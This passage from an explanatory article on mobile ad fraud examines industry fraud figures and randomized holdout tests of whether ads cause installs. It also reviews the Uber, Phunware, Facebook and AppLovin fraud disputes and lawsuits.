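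Organic traffic's share of fake installs can rise without any fraudsters moving to it. Suppose there were 58 fake installs from affiliates, 35 in organic traffic and 7 elsewhere, and a year later there were 37, 35 and 4. Organic traffic's share would rise from 35% to 46% with no change in the number of organic fakes. The fraud rate for finance apps on Android barely moved, which makes such a large fall in total fakes unlikely. But AppsFlyer also reports that the fraud rate within organic finance traffic stayed at about 32%, so the data would also fit a simpler explanation, that finance apps got more of their installs organically and the fakes grew in proportion.

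Vietnam provides a clearer sign of deliberate activity. Fraud made up 33% to 34% of organic Android installs there for three quarters, then collapsed in the fourth. AppsFlyer attributes this pattern to a single operation that was eventually blocked.

### Why anyone would fake an organic install

Across all apps, 52% of the fraud AppsFlyer detected was in organic traffic. This is puzzling because no network gets paid for an organic install. In AppsFlyer's *Organic Traffic Is Now the Single Largest Ad Fraud Channel* (2026), the company's Adam Smart suggests that fake organic users lower the standard by which advertisers judge paid users, so fraudulent paid users no longer stand out. Smart leaves open whether fraudsters intend this.

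Spoiling an app's organic figures seems unlikely to be the main motive for faking organic installs. A fraudster who did so would bear the whole cost, while every other fraudster attacking the app would share the benefit. AppsFlyer's full report gives more ordinary explanations. Some fakes are failed attempts to get paid, where the system didn't match the install to an ad. Others give new devices a believable history before fraudsters use those devices for paid fraud. In food and drink apps, bots install the app to collect referral bonuses and first-order discounts, so the money comes from the promotion and no ad network is involved.

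Given the 52% figure, an advertiser shouldn't treat organic users as a clean sample of real customers, or assume that a network is honest because its users resemble organic users. But the figure doesn't mean that half of stolen advertising money goes through organic traffic.

### How far to trust the industry's figures

AppsFlyer's sample covers 106.4 billion installs from 246,000 apps. A sample this large makes chance errors tiny, but it doesn't correct for fraud that AppsFlyer fails to recognize or genuine installs that it rejects by mistake. AppsFlyer also sells fraud detection, so it benefits commercially from alarming figures.

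A detected fraud rate depends on both how much fraud there is and how much of it the detector finds. If 20% of installs are fake and the detector finds 70% of them, the reported rate is 14%. If fakes rise to 28% of installs and become convincing enough that the detector finds only half, the reported rate is still 14%. AppsFlyer admits that convincing fakes are the most likely to go uncounted "in any fraud report, including this one."

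The same problem affects comparisons between channels. AppsFlyer finds a fraud rate of about 40% among affiliates and about 1% among self-reporting networks such as Meta and Google. It argues that these networks' closed systems leave less room for manipulation, which is probably true. But the networks also don't share their click data, so the 36-to-one gap partly reflects that AppsFlyer has less to inspect.

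The report also introduces *Real Users Lift*, which it defines as the ratio of fake installs to real ones. If the lift is *L*, the fake share of all installs is *L*/(1 + *L*). The published rates fit this definition, though the report's explanations in words don't always. For gambling apps on Android in late 2025, a lift of 175% implies that 64% of installs were fake, which matches the fraud rate AppsFlyer gives for that quarter.

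| | Real Users Lift | Fake share it implies | AppsFlyer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General example | 20% | 17% | Four fake installs for each real user |
| Finance, Android | 50–53% | 33–35% | One fake install for each real user |
| Gambling, Android, late 2025 | 175% | 64% | Nearly two fake installs for each real user |
| Social media, iPhone, spring 2025 | 275% | 73% | Three in four installs fake |

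The first explanation is badly wrong, because a lift of 20% means one fake install for every five real users. Four fakes for each real user would be a lift of 400%. The finance figure means one fake for every two real users, so about a third of the installs are fake. But AppsFlyer's press release claims that "approximately half" of what finance advertisers think they are acquiring does not exist, and PPC Land (2026) repeated the claim.

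AppsFlyer also describes the fake installs as ones that advertisers paid for. But the lift figures match its overall fraud rates, which seem to include organic installs, so multiplying them by an advertising budget would overstate the loss. The fraud rates are still useful for comparing one quarter with the next, as long as the detection methods haven't changed much.

### AI on both sides

Fraudsters and the companies that pursue them now both use AI, and most of the figures on this come from companies that sell fraud protection. In a press release, Adex reported that AI was involved in 52% of the ad fraud schemes it detected (Sultan, 2026, *ADEX*). Adex says AI makes familiar scams cheaper and harder to detect, and it expects AI shopping assistants to become targets. The 52% is a share of schemes, so it doesn't show how much money they took or whether they would have worked without AI.

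Yicai's *广告流量造假手段“进化”，AI工具加入反欺诈“攻防战”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes fraudsters who have moved from stealing credit for real users to creating convincing virtual ones with AI. Ziv Peled, an AppsFlyer executive, told Yicai that the company is adding more AI to its own detection in response. He expects advertisers to compete less on buying users cheaply and more on telling which users are real. In August, MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reported that advertising executives were calling on Apple, Google, Microsoft and other app store owners to do more.

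SlopAds also had a connection to AI, though its importance is unclear. HUMAN Security found AI-themed services on the operators' server and saw the operators training an AI tool there, but the fraud the company documented relied on ordinary code.

AI makes it easier for defenders to examine apps the way a person would. Adhive uses a language model to make its emulator look like a device in regular use and to help distinguish suspicious page openings from normal ones. *MANA* (2026) describes an AI agent that navigates an app's screens to locate ads, and reports better coverage and efficiency than earlier tools. Someone still has to decide whether the ads it finds are fraudulent.

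Agarwal wants detectors to learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, because fixed rules catch only known kinds of fraud. ClickScanner used the same approach, and it detects new kinds of fraud well as long as they look unusual. AI agents that use a phone much as a person would are harder to detect. An agent that taps through an app with its own timing isn't copying anyone's clicks, so Clicktok would have no original clicks to match against, and the agent would have no reason to repeat the bait clicks.

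## Testing whether the paid installs would have happened anyway

Fraud detection can show that a click or an install is false, but not whether a real user would have installed the app without the ad. The most reliable way to find out is to withhold the ad from some people, chosen at random, and count how many of them install the app anyway.

### A randomized holdout

Suppose the taxi company takes two million people its ads would normally reach and randomly splits them into two groups. One group sees the ads, and the other, the *holdout*, doesn't. After a month the company counts every install in both groups, whether or not the tracking system credited it to an ad.

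| | Shown the ads | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All installs | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Installs credited to the ads | 600 | 0 |
| Payment at $2 each | $1,200 | $0 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike apart from the ads. About 1,000 people in the first group would therefore have installed the app anyway, and the ads caused the other 100 installs, called *incremental installs*. The company paid $1,200 for these, or $12 each, while its dashboard shows a price of $2 per credited install. If an extra user is worth $6 to the company, it should pay no more than $1 per credited install.

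*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that stealing credit doesn't distort a holdout test, because the test compares total outcomes regardless of which channel gets the credit. If a network reported enough false clicks to claim 900 of the 1,100 installs, the total would still be 1,100. The company would pay $1,800 for the same 100 extra users, and the test would show that each one cost $18.

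### Finding the people who would have seen the ad

The table assumes that the company knows who in the holdout would have seen its ads. Usually it doesn't, because it buys ads in auctions and can't tell which ones it will win. Suppose it assigns five million people to each group, and only one million in the first group see an ad. It can't simply compare that million with everybody else, because the people who saw an ad probably spend more time online, and the ad system picked them as likely customers.

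The simplest valid method, *intent-to-treat*, compares all five million people in each group, including those who never saw the ad. If the other four million in each group install at the same 0.1% rate, the groups total 5,100 and 5,000 installs. The difference is still 100, but its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) rises from 46 to about 100, so the company can no longer tell the effect from chance.

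A *placebo* test removes this extra noise by showing the holdout an unrelated ad, often for a charity. The company then compares people who saw the taxi ad with people who saw the charity ad. But the charity ads cost money, and the comparison becomes unreliable when an algorithm chooses the audience. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) explain in *Ghost Ads* that the algorithm picks people likely to respond to each ad, so the two ads reach different kinds of people.

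They propose *ghost ads* instead. When someone in the holdout visits a page, the ad platform works out whether the taxi ad would have won the auction. If so, it records a "ghost" view and shows the ad that would have run without the taxi company, which may be a competitor's. This costs the advertiser nothing. If a website might refuse the winning ad, the platform predicts the winner for people in both groups before checking which group each person is in. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022), which proposes bidding on incremental results, says these predictions can introduce bias. Johnson and colleagues used the method for a sports retailer that advertised to people who had already looked at its products, and found that the ads raised sales by about 11%.

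In Facebook's version, the advertiser's ad still enters auctions for people in the holdout, but when it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up ad instead. The comparison covers everyone for whom the ad entered at least one auction, including some people outside the holdout who never saw it.

### Regional tests and eBay

An advertiser that can't identify individual users can randomize by region instead. It records installs everywhere for a few weeks, turns its ads off in randomly chosen regions, and compares the changes. Suppose weekly installs rise 2% where the ads continue and fall from 10,000 to 9,700 where they stop. If the ads had stayed on, installs in the second group should have risen to about 10,200, so the ads were causing roughly 500 installs a week there. This method needs no phone identifiers, which helps on iPhones, but a country has far fewer regions than people, and a storm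 or festival in any region can distort the result.

eBay ran the best-known regional test, described in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015). The company first stopped buying ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. People searching for "eBay" had been clicking the ad because it was at the top, like the customers of network B in the taxi example.

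For other search terms, eBay turned off its Google ads in about 30% of US media markets for two months, and sales there barely changed. The estimated return on the spending was −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%, so eBay was probably losing money on the ads. A conventional statistical analysis of spending and sales had put the return above 1,600%, even with controls. The ads brought in new and infrequent buyers, but most of the money went on reaching regular customers who would have bought anyway.

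### How many people a test needs

The taxi company's result is uncertain. With a standard error of 46, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 190 incremental installs, so each one cost between $6 and $118.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the install rates with and without ads. In the example this comes to 7.85 × 0.0021 / 0.0001², or 1.65 million. Smaller effects need much larger groups:

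| Increase in installs caused by the ads | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.43 million |
| 10% | 1.65 million |
| 5% | 6.4 million |
| 2% | 40 million |

The number of installs matters more than the number of people. Using a slightly more lenient test, Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain (2018) calculate in *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* that detecting a 10% increase takes about 1,350 conversions in the control group. That requires a control group of 27,000 people if 5% of them convert, but 1.35 million at the taxi app's rate of 0.1%.

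Measuring profit is harder still, because some customers spend far more than others. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyzes 25 experiments in which large American retailers and financial companies spent $2.8 million on ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost $0.14 per person. To earn a 25% return at a 50% profit margin, they had to raise sales by $0.35 per person, but sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75.

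With a million people in each group, a test would detect a campaign this successful about 95% of the time. With 100,000 in each, the test would miss it 74% of the time. Distinguishing a 15% return from a −5% return would typically take hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is over 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small companies or new products, where the same ads can make a larger difference.

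### Uber turns off its ads

Uber discovered its ad fraud problem by accident. Kevin Frisch, who ran its performance marketing in 2017, described what happened in a Marketing Today podcast episode, *Historic Ad Fraud at Uber with Kevin Frisch*. Uber's chief executive kept receiving complaints about Uber ads on the right-wing site Breitbart, even though Frisch had already ordered the ad networks to stop running them there. According to Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Frisch cut off every network that might be responsible. Those networks accounted for about 10% of Uber's rider advertising budget of nearly $150 million a year. The number of new riders didn't fall.

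His team then went through the log files, and Uber eventually cut about $100 million of the annual spending. Frisch said it "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs." Installs that Uber had been crediting to ads now appeared as organic. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* reports a similar claim from Uber's legal complaint, that when Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017, organic installs rose by almost exactly as many as paid installs fell.

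Every install counts as either paid or organic, so if the total stays the same, one must rise by as much as the other falls. The match between the two changes therefore adds no evidence beyond the steady total.

Frisch recalls that Uber paid the networks when a new rider took a first trip with a working credit card. So Uber knew that the riders were real, but paying for the first trip rather than the install did not stop networks from falsely claiming credit for them.

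A switch-off is weaker evidence than a randomized test because other things may have changed between the two periods it compares. Shortly before the cuts, the "Delete Uber" protest had cost the company riders. If demand was recovering just as the ads stopped, the recovery could have hidden some of the damage from stopping them. Signups also vary by season. In spring 2018, Uber's signups fell for weeks, much as they had a year earlier, while its Facebook spending stayed steady. If Uber had turned off its ads at the start of that slump, the seasonal drop would have made them look effective.

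But these problems probably couldn't hide the effect of a cut this large. Frisch used $20 as an example of what a network charged for a rider. At that price, $100 million should have bought five million riders a year, or about 96,000 a week. Uber would surely have noticed losing that many, though it could have missed a loss a tenth that size.

### Uber tests Facebook

A year later Uber ran a proper holdout on a different channel. Sundar, who led the analysis of its rider advertising in the United States and Canada, noticed that the cost per new rider kept changing even though Facebook ad spending was flat. This suggested that signups had little to do with the ads. His market research supported this, since almost everyone in North America who was ever going to use Uber already did.

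Uber withheld its Facebook ads from a control group for three months. Sundar reports that the test conclusively showed no incremental effect, and that Uber then stopped the ads, saving $35 million a year. He gives no sample size or margin of error, so the ads may have had an effect too small for the test to detect. Uber kept advertising to riders in Latin America, Europe and Asia, where it had not reached the same conclusion.

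*Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) examines what happened when a major mobile game developer shut off its install ads, and its findings are the opposite of Uber's experience. The ads had been increasing organic installs, because paid installs lifted the games in the app store's charts and more people found them there. The study found no sign that the ads had been taking credit for organic installs. The difference from Uber makes sense, since many people look for a game by browsing the charts, whereas someone who wants Uber types its name.

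This effect can make a holdout test understate what the ads do, because people in the holdout see the same charts. Suppose that without any ads, each of the taxi company's two groups would have produced 950 installs. The ads then caused 150 extra installs in the first group and 50 in the holdout. The true cost is $6 per incremental install, but the test shows $12 because it counts only the difference between the groups. A regional test within one country has the same problem if the charts cover the whole country.

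### Can statistics replace the experiment?

Experiments are expensive and withhold ads from possible customers, so advertisers often try to estimate an ad's effect from ordinary campaign data, by comparing people who saw the ad with similar people who didn't. But targeting can easily account for more of the difference between the two groups than the ad does. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000, but it goes to people who are 10% more likely to buy anyway. They calculate that the bias is 600 times the ad's effect, which is right only if they mean ten percentage points. If targeting raises the chance of buying from 1% to 1.1%, the bias is six times the effect, which is still enough to ruin the estimate.

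Researchers from Northwestern University and Facebook tested whether better data solves this. In half of the 15 experiments in an early comparison, every statistical method misjudged the increase in purchases by a factor of three (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023, *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*).

In a much larger study, *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) used 663 Facebook experiments from 2019 and 2020, with a median size of 7.3 million people. They recorded the true effect from the holdout, then tried to recover it without the holdout by comparing people in the test group who had seen the ad with those who hadn't. They had over 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's prediction of who would respond. They used two methods. *Propensity score matching* compares people who were equally likely to see the ad, and *double machine learning*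 also models how likely each person is to act.

| Median increase in | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method made the ads look three to five times as effective as they were. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on the details of each auction, which the platforms typically don't store. An advertiser or a measurement partner has less information than Facebook, so its estimates would probably be less accurate.

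Last-click figures were more accurate than this might suggest, at least on Facebook. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, compared them with 2,226 experimental results. Last-click credit overstated the incremental results per dollar by a factor of 1.33 on average, 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel. The factor is six in the taxi example and was apparently far higher at Uber, so an advertiser can't apply the average to its own campaigns. The researchers also warn that the overstatement may be larger for search ads, because people who search often already intend to buy.

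They then trained a model to predict a campaign's incremental results from its last-click figures and other features. The model explained 88% of the variation between campaigns, while last-click figures taken at face value explained 19%. It explained 72% for advertisers outside its training data, and 37% when it was trained on only 50 experiments. An ad platform can therefore run fewer experiments with the model, but it still needs hundreds.

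### Waste and fraud

Low incrementality doesn't prove fraud. In the taxi example, 500 of the 600 credited installs would have happened anyway, and the holdout gives the same result whether the network forged clicks or, like network B, broke no rule. eBay wasted money on ads for searches of its own name without anyone having to forge a click, and Sundar attributes the Facebook result to a saturated market.

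Uber stopped buying the Facebook ads, but it sued over the other networks, and its case against them rests on different evidence. Frisch describes apps with about 1,000 monthly users that had supposedly produced tens of thousands of installs, and battery-saving apps that sent a click as soon as someone typed "Uber" into the app store.

A good test result also doesn't prove that a network is honest. A network could bring in the 100 extra users with genuine ads and claim the other 500 installs through click flooding. Honest advertising often works. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, found median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions across 432 experiments on Google's display network.

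### How to game a holdout

Publicly documented cases of a network rigging a holdout are hard to find. One likely reason is that networks earn most of their money from credited installs, so they gain little by improving a test result. If advertisers paid for incremental installs instead, networks would have several ways to cheat.

The most direct way to cheat a holdout test is to fabricate installs. Stolen credit doesn't change the test's result, but fake installs do because they are counted as real. Suppose the network invents 100 installs in the group that sees the ads. The groups now show 1,200 and 1,000 installs, and the company pays $1,400 for 700 credited installs. The measured cost per incremental install falls from $12 to $7, while the true cost rises to $14. A network can do this whenever it knows who is in which group, and it usually has to know that to withhold the ads.

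Missing data can create a false effect without any fake installs. Suppose the ads do nothing and each group has 1,000 installs, but the platform can match 42% of them to people in the first group and only 40% in the holdout. The test shows 420 installs against 400, an apparent increase of 5%. This could happen by accident if clicking an ad makes a person easier to identify. Even equal losses make the test less precise. If the platform matches 40% of installs in both of the original groups, it sees 440 and 400, a difference well within the range of chance. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for such losses and can return "unresolved" as well as yes or no.

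A seller can also run many tests and publish only the best results. If 20 useless campaigns each have a 5% chance of passing, one will pass on average. Small tests also exaggerate the effect when only statistically significant results count. In the taxi example, a difference has to reach about 90 installs to be significant. If the true effect is 50 installs, every result that passes overstates it by more than three-quarters.

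Advertisers make cheating easier when they reuse old experimental results. Gordon and colleagues mention a common practice in which advertisers use one experiment to estimate what share of credited installs is incremental, then apply that share to later campaigns. The taxi company would count one in six credited installs as incremental. If the network then used click flooding to double its credited installs to 1,200, the company would estimate 200 incremental installs when there were still only 100. Models that predict incrementality from last-click figures assume that the relationship between the two stays stable, so they have the same weakness if networks can inflate those figures.

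Large platforms usually run the tests of their own ads, so advertisers also have to trust the platform's calculations. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed a bug that had given advertisers incorrect test results for about a year. There is no suggestion that this was deliberate, but most advertisers had no way to check.

An advertiser can make cheating harder by assigning the groups itself and keeping a small holdout at all times. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* recommends building randomization into every campaign, which also leaves no separate test period in which a network can behave well. The advertiser can guard against fabricated installs by counting purchases from its own records instead. But if only one installer in ten buys something, detecting the same 10% increase takes about 16.5 million people in each group.

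## Audits, delayed payment and lawsuits

An advertiser can use a holdout test to decide whether to stop buying ads, but the test doesn't recover money already spent. An advertiser that suspects fraud can demand the network's records, refuse to pay, ask for a refund, delay future payments, drop the network or sue. AdExchanger reports that most advertisers drop the network and ask for their money back, and that the network then usually finds a less experienced client. Eric Seufert, editor of the trade site Mobile Dev Memo, told AdExchanger that networks can improve their traffic very quickly once a client complains. He takes this as a sign that they know what they are selling.

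### Checking the logs

A network's summary report may give only totals. To check them, the advertiser needs the raw logs, which list each click with its time, the phone's identifier and the app or site where the ad ran. It also needs to compare the logs with records that the network doesn't control.

According to AdExchanger's summary, Uber's 2019 complaint against five ad networks relies on such comparisons. Reports allegedly showed 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads that a network called YouAppi had placed in a flashlight app, but the app had only 54,735 daily users. The average user would have had to see about 32 Uber ads a day to produce that many clicks at a click rate of about 3%, the rate implied by Adjust's prices for shopping apps.

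Two other networks, BidMotion and Hydrane, had reported buying most of their ads from exchanges such as MoPub. Uber asked MoPub, which was "unaware of any such purchases." Both networks also claimed to advertise only inside apps, where an ad can normally pass on the phone's identifier, but they almost never supplied one. Uber's measurement partner, Tune, therefore had to match nearly all of their installs by a less precise method that guesses whether two records come from the same phone.

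An advertiser should secure its right to the logs in the contract and keep its own copies, because a network suspected of fraud has a reason to discard them. Without these records, the advertiser may be unable to prove its case. In November 2021, Facebook defeated a lawsuit over clicks from fake accounts because the advertiser had no evidence that it had paid for any invalid clicks, according to Covington (2022), the law firm that defended Facebook. Such evidence is hard to get from a platform that doesn't share its click data.

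### Paying late

Withholding money is easier than getting it back. In 2008 Benjamin Edelman, a researcher who investigates online advertising, proposed in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* that merchants use this advantage more by paying affiliates later. He found that merchants who caught an affiliate cheating usually withheld the current month's earnings and wrote off earlier payments, so affiliates had little to lose by cheating. In his academic paper on the idea, Edelman calls such affiliates *judgment-proof*, meaning that a merchant who won a lawsuit against them could not collect the money.

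Edelman supposes that a merchant has a 50% chance of catching a cheat within one month and an 80% chance within three. Suppose a cheating network bills $10,000 for a month's installs and gets nothing if the advertiser catches it before the payment date. At those odds, it collects an average of $5,000 if the advertiser pays after one month and $2,000 after three. Its profit is that amount minus what it spends on the fraud, for example on adware traffic.

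| Cost of the fraud | Average profit, paid after one month | Average profit, paid after three months |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| $6,000 | −$1,000 | −$4,000 |

Waiting three months to pay deters a cheat who spends $3,000, but not one who spends $1,000. Edelman concedes that cheats with unusually high margins are hard to deter. Late payment therefore probably wouldn't stop click flooding, which costs almost nothing. The advertiser would still lose less, since it would catch more of the fraud before paying.

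Honest networks have to wait too. Suppose an honest network pays its publishers $8,000 for every $10,000 it bills, and borrows that money at 1.5% a month. Waiting two more months costs it $240, and Edelman recommends paying a bonus to make up for the delay. If an advertiser has 95 honest networks and five cheats that each spend $3,000, the bonuses cost $22,800 a month and deterring the cheats saves $25,000. With only four cheats among the 100 networks, the bonuses would cost $23,040 and save $20,000. Edelman also suggests paying trusted partners sooner, which can reduce the cost of the bonuses.

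Edelman (2009), in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of its fraud by delaying payment, without lowering its profit. Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud* reports that the delay was two to four months and the network had 4,357 affiliates. The estimate comes from a model, so its accuracy depends on how well the model describes what cheats would do.

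Payment terms in 2008 varied widely. Amazon paid its affiliates about 60 days after the end of the month, close to what Edelman had in mind. Some networks offered weekly payment to partners who earned more than $1,000 or $5,000 a week, so they had the least time to check their highest-earning partners. Google's AdSense paid after about 30 days, but its published policy was to withhold only money earned after an investigation had begun, which gave up much of the benefit of paying late.

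### Uber and its agency

Refusing to pay can also lead to a lawsuit. After Uber stopped its campaign in early 2017, it did not pay outstanding bills from its agency, Fetch, or from the ad network Phunware. On September 18, 2017, Uber sued Fetch in a California federal court. *Uber Says Mobile Ad Co. Took It For An $83M Ride* (Reddan, 2017) reports Uber's allegation that Fetch doctored data to make the campaign look more successful. According to Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018), Uber had paid Fetch more than $82.5 million and put its damages at $50 million or more.

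Fetch replied that both companies had known about the risk of fraud when they made the deal. According to The Register's *Fetch calls Uber's bluff*, Fetch said it had suggested anti-fraud tools and warned Uber about certain suppliers, but that Uber had followed this advice inconsistently. Fetch also said Uber had given it the highest possible ratings until a new team took over in early 2017 and "pretended it had no prior knowledge" of the risk.

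Uber withdrew the federal case on December 22 and said it would pursue related claims in a state court. Fetch suggested that Uber was afraid of losing before the judge who had just taken over the case. On January 2, 2018, Fetch sued Uber in the same federal court for more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices.

Phunware had started the state case by suing Uber in September 2017 over invoices of about $3 million. Uber responded in November with claims against Phunware and Fetch. According to a quarterly report Phunware filed in August 2020, Uber settled its claims against Fetch in March 2019 on terms Phunware did not know. The settlement did not establish whether Fetch had done anything wrong.

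### Five networks and $70 million

In June 2019, Uber sued the ad networks Hydrane, BidMotion, Taptica, YouAppi and AdAction Interactive. It alleged that the five had collected $70 million through Fetch between 2015 and 2017, and that a material part of the money had paid for fraudulent, invisible or nonexistent ads.

The flashlight app example was less persuasive in court than it is on paper. YouAppi (2020), a brief asking the court to dismiss the case, quotes an earlier order on the complaint. The court had found it unclear how inflated click counts harmed Uber, because nobody earned anything from clicks that didn't lead to an install. It had also found that Uber had not explained in the complaint how YouAppi would have known the counts were false.

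The court was deciding whether Uber had alleged enough and made no finding about whether the clicks were real. But its reasoning shows a difficulty in suing over click flooding, because the advertiser has to connect the false clicks to installs it paid for.

YouAppi also argued that it had not controlled the records. Tune tracked the clicks and assigned the credit, and Fetch compiled the reports that Uber read. As for the missing phone identifiers, YouAppi said Uber had agreed to tracking without them because mobile websites can't supply them. When several companies divide the work, an advertiser may struggle to prove that any one of them knew what was wrong.

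Taptica (2019) said the claims appeared to be without merit. In December 2020 its owner, Tremor International, agreed to pay Uber $1.7 million to settle the lawsuit (Bhunjun, 2020, *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit*). Tremor admitted no wrongdoing and said it wanted to avoid the cost of a long case, according to London South East's *Tremor reaches settlement in dispute with Uber*. No court had ruled on the claims against Taptica.

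The fraud researcher Augustine Fou told AdExchanger that Uber would never get its money back from the unnamed companies in the suit.

### Phunware and the missing logs

In July 2019, Uber expanded its claims against Phunware, accusing the company, its chief executive Alan Knitowski and three former employees of obtaining $17 million by fraud. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* describes Uber's allegations that Phunware used click flooding and bought traffic that sent people to the app store without their tapping anything. Phunware's scripts allegedly filled placement reports with app names picked at random from a list. In one case, Uber said, Phunware reported clicks from the game Temple Run 2 that had come from a pornographic search site.

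Two Phunware employees had investigated the campaign and, according to Uber, found that most installs credited to the company were fraudulent. The complaint also quotes an internal email from October 2016 about the need to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on."

Uber then accused Phunware of destroying evidence. According to Reed Smith, the law firm that represented Uber, the missing material included a whistleblower's files on the fraud and the logs showing where Uber's ads had run. Albarazi (2020) reports in *Uber Says Co. Destroyed Proof It Posted Ads On Porn Sites* that in July 2020 Uber asked for $17 million and for terminating sanctions, which end a dispute without a trial.

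The court had already ordered Phunware to pay $78,000 in a dispute over evidence. On August 12, 2020, it granted part of Uber's new request for sanctions and struck out Phunware's claim for its invoices and its defense against Uber's claims. This allowed Uber to seek a default judgment, although it still had to prove its losses at a hearing and Phunware planned to appeal. Reed Smith says the evidence confirmed the click flooding. But the court imposed the sanctions for Phunware's conduct during the lawsuit, and no trial tested the allegations of fraud.

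The two companies settled on October 9, before that hearing. Under Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020), Uber was to receive $6 million: $4.5 million from Phunware in three installments and $1.5 million from insurers on behalf of the individuals. Every party denied wrongdoing and paid its own lawyers. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021) confirms that the company paid the last installment in September 2021 and that the case against it ended for good on October 13.

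Uber collected about a third of what it had asked for, after three years of litigation. Phunware also gave up its claim against Uber, so Uber kept the roughly $3 million it had refused to pay. Phunware had spent more than $2 million on legal and other costs, according to the company filing in Benzinga's *Phunware In 8-K Discloses On Oct. 9, Co. Entered Settlement Agreement* (2020).

Tremor's payment and the settlements with known terms brought Uber a total of $7.7 million, or 9% of the $82.5 million it said it had paid Fetch. Fetch may also have paid Uber something. Either way, Uber saved far more by cutting its ads, about $100 million a year by Frisch's estimate.

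### Facebook and faked ad clicks

Facebook was in a stronger position to enforce its rules because it ran the ad system and could examine the clicks itself. In August 2019 it sued two app developers, LionMobi of Hong Kong and JediMobi of Singapore, which earned money by showing Facebook's ads in their apps. Romero (2019), in *Enforcing Against Click Injection Fraud*, alleged that the apps infected users' phones with malware that faked clicks on these ads.

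Facebook called this "click injection", a name also used for stealing credit for installs, but it did not accuse the developers of that. The fake clicks earned money directly, whether or not anyone installed an app. Marketing-Interactive's *HK app developer LionMobi refutes Facebook's ad fraud allegations* confuses the two by explaining the case with AppsFlyer's definition of click injection, which describes stealing credit for installs.

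According to MediaPost's *Facebook Sues Two Developers Over Mobile Ad Fraud*, the complaint described software that imitated a user's movements and waited long enough for a person to have seen the ad. Facebook alleged that the scheme involved over 40 million ad impressions in the last three months of 2018. LionMobi denied ever earning illegal income this way. Like Cheetah Mobile, it blamed other companies' SDKs, and it said it had removed the suspect code after learning of the problem that December.

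Facebook banned both developers and refunded the affected advertisers. The developers settled in March 2021, agreeing to pay damages, accept a permanent ban from Facebook and its ad network, and give Facebook information about click fraud. Facebook's announcement doesn't include the amount of the damages, and the settlement doesn't establish whose code made the clicks.

### AppLovin and installs without consent

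AppLovin, the advertising company that owns Adjust, faces an unresolved dispute over whether people agreed to install certain apps. In *AppLovin Nonconsensual Installs*, Edelman alleges that tapping an AppLovin ad on some Android phones, even by accident, could install another app without a request for consent. Samsung, T-Mobile and other partners had put software on the phones that could install apps for AppLovin.

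Edelman converted AppLovin's software back into readable code and traced the steps from a tap to an installation. The code contained the label "InstallOnClose", which suggests that closing the ad could also install the app. Edelman collected 208 complaints from users. Most said they had not been asked for approval, and a few described a countdown that ended in an installation.

The two kinds of evidence support each other because the complaints match particular paths in the code. But they don't show how often this happened, and people who had agreed to an installation would have had no reason to complain. The cost to advertisers is also unclear. An advertiser that pays for first openings would lose money only on the unwanted apps that people opened.

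Edelman also had a financial interest. Edelman discloses in *AppLovin* (2025) that an investment firm skeptical of the company paid for an investigation from January to June 2025. After completing the research, Edelman took a position that would profit if AppLovin's share price fell, but no longer held it by October 16. These interests are a reason to check the work carefully, and other programmers can do so because Edelman published the relevant code.

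AppLovin denies the allegation. Its chief executive, Adam Foroughi, wrote in February 2025 that every download results from "an explicit user choice". In October the company told Bloomberg that users never get downloads "without explicitly requesting it." By then it had ended Array, the product involved, which it described as a test that was "not economically viable for us."

In *SEC Complaint about AppLovin Nonconsensual Installs*, Edelman (2025) calls these statements false and asks the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate them. Edelman points out that for seven quarters, AppLovin's filings had described Array as a source of future growth. These filings cast doubt on the company's explanation for closing the product, but don't settle whether users had consented.

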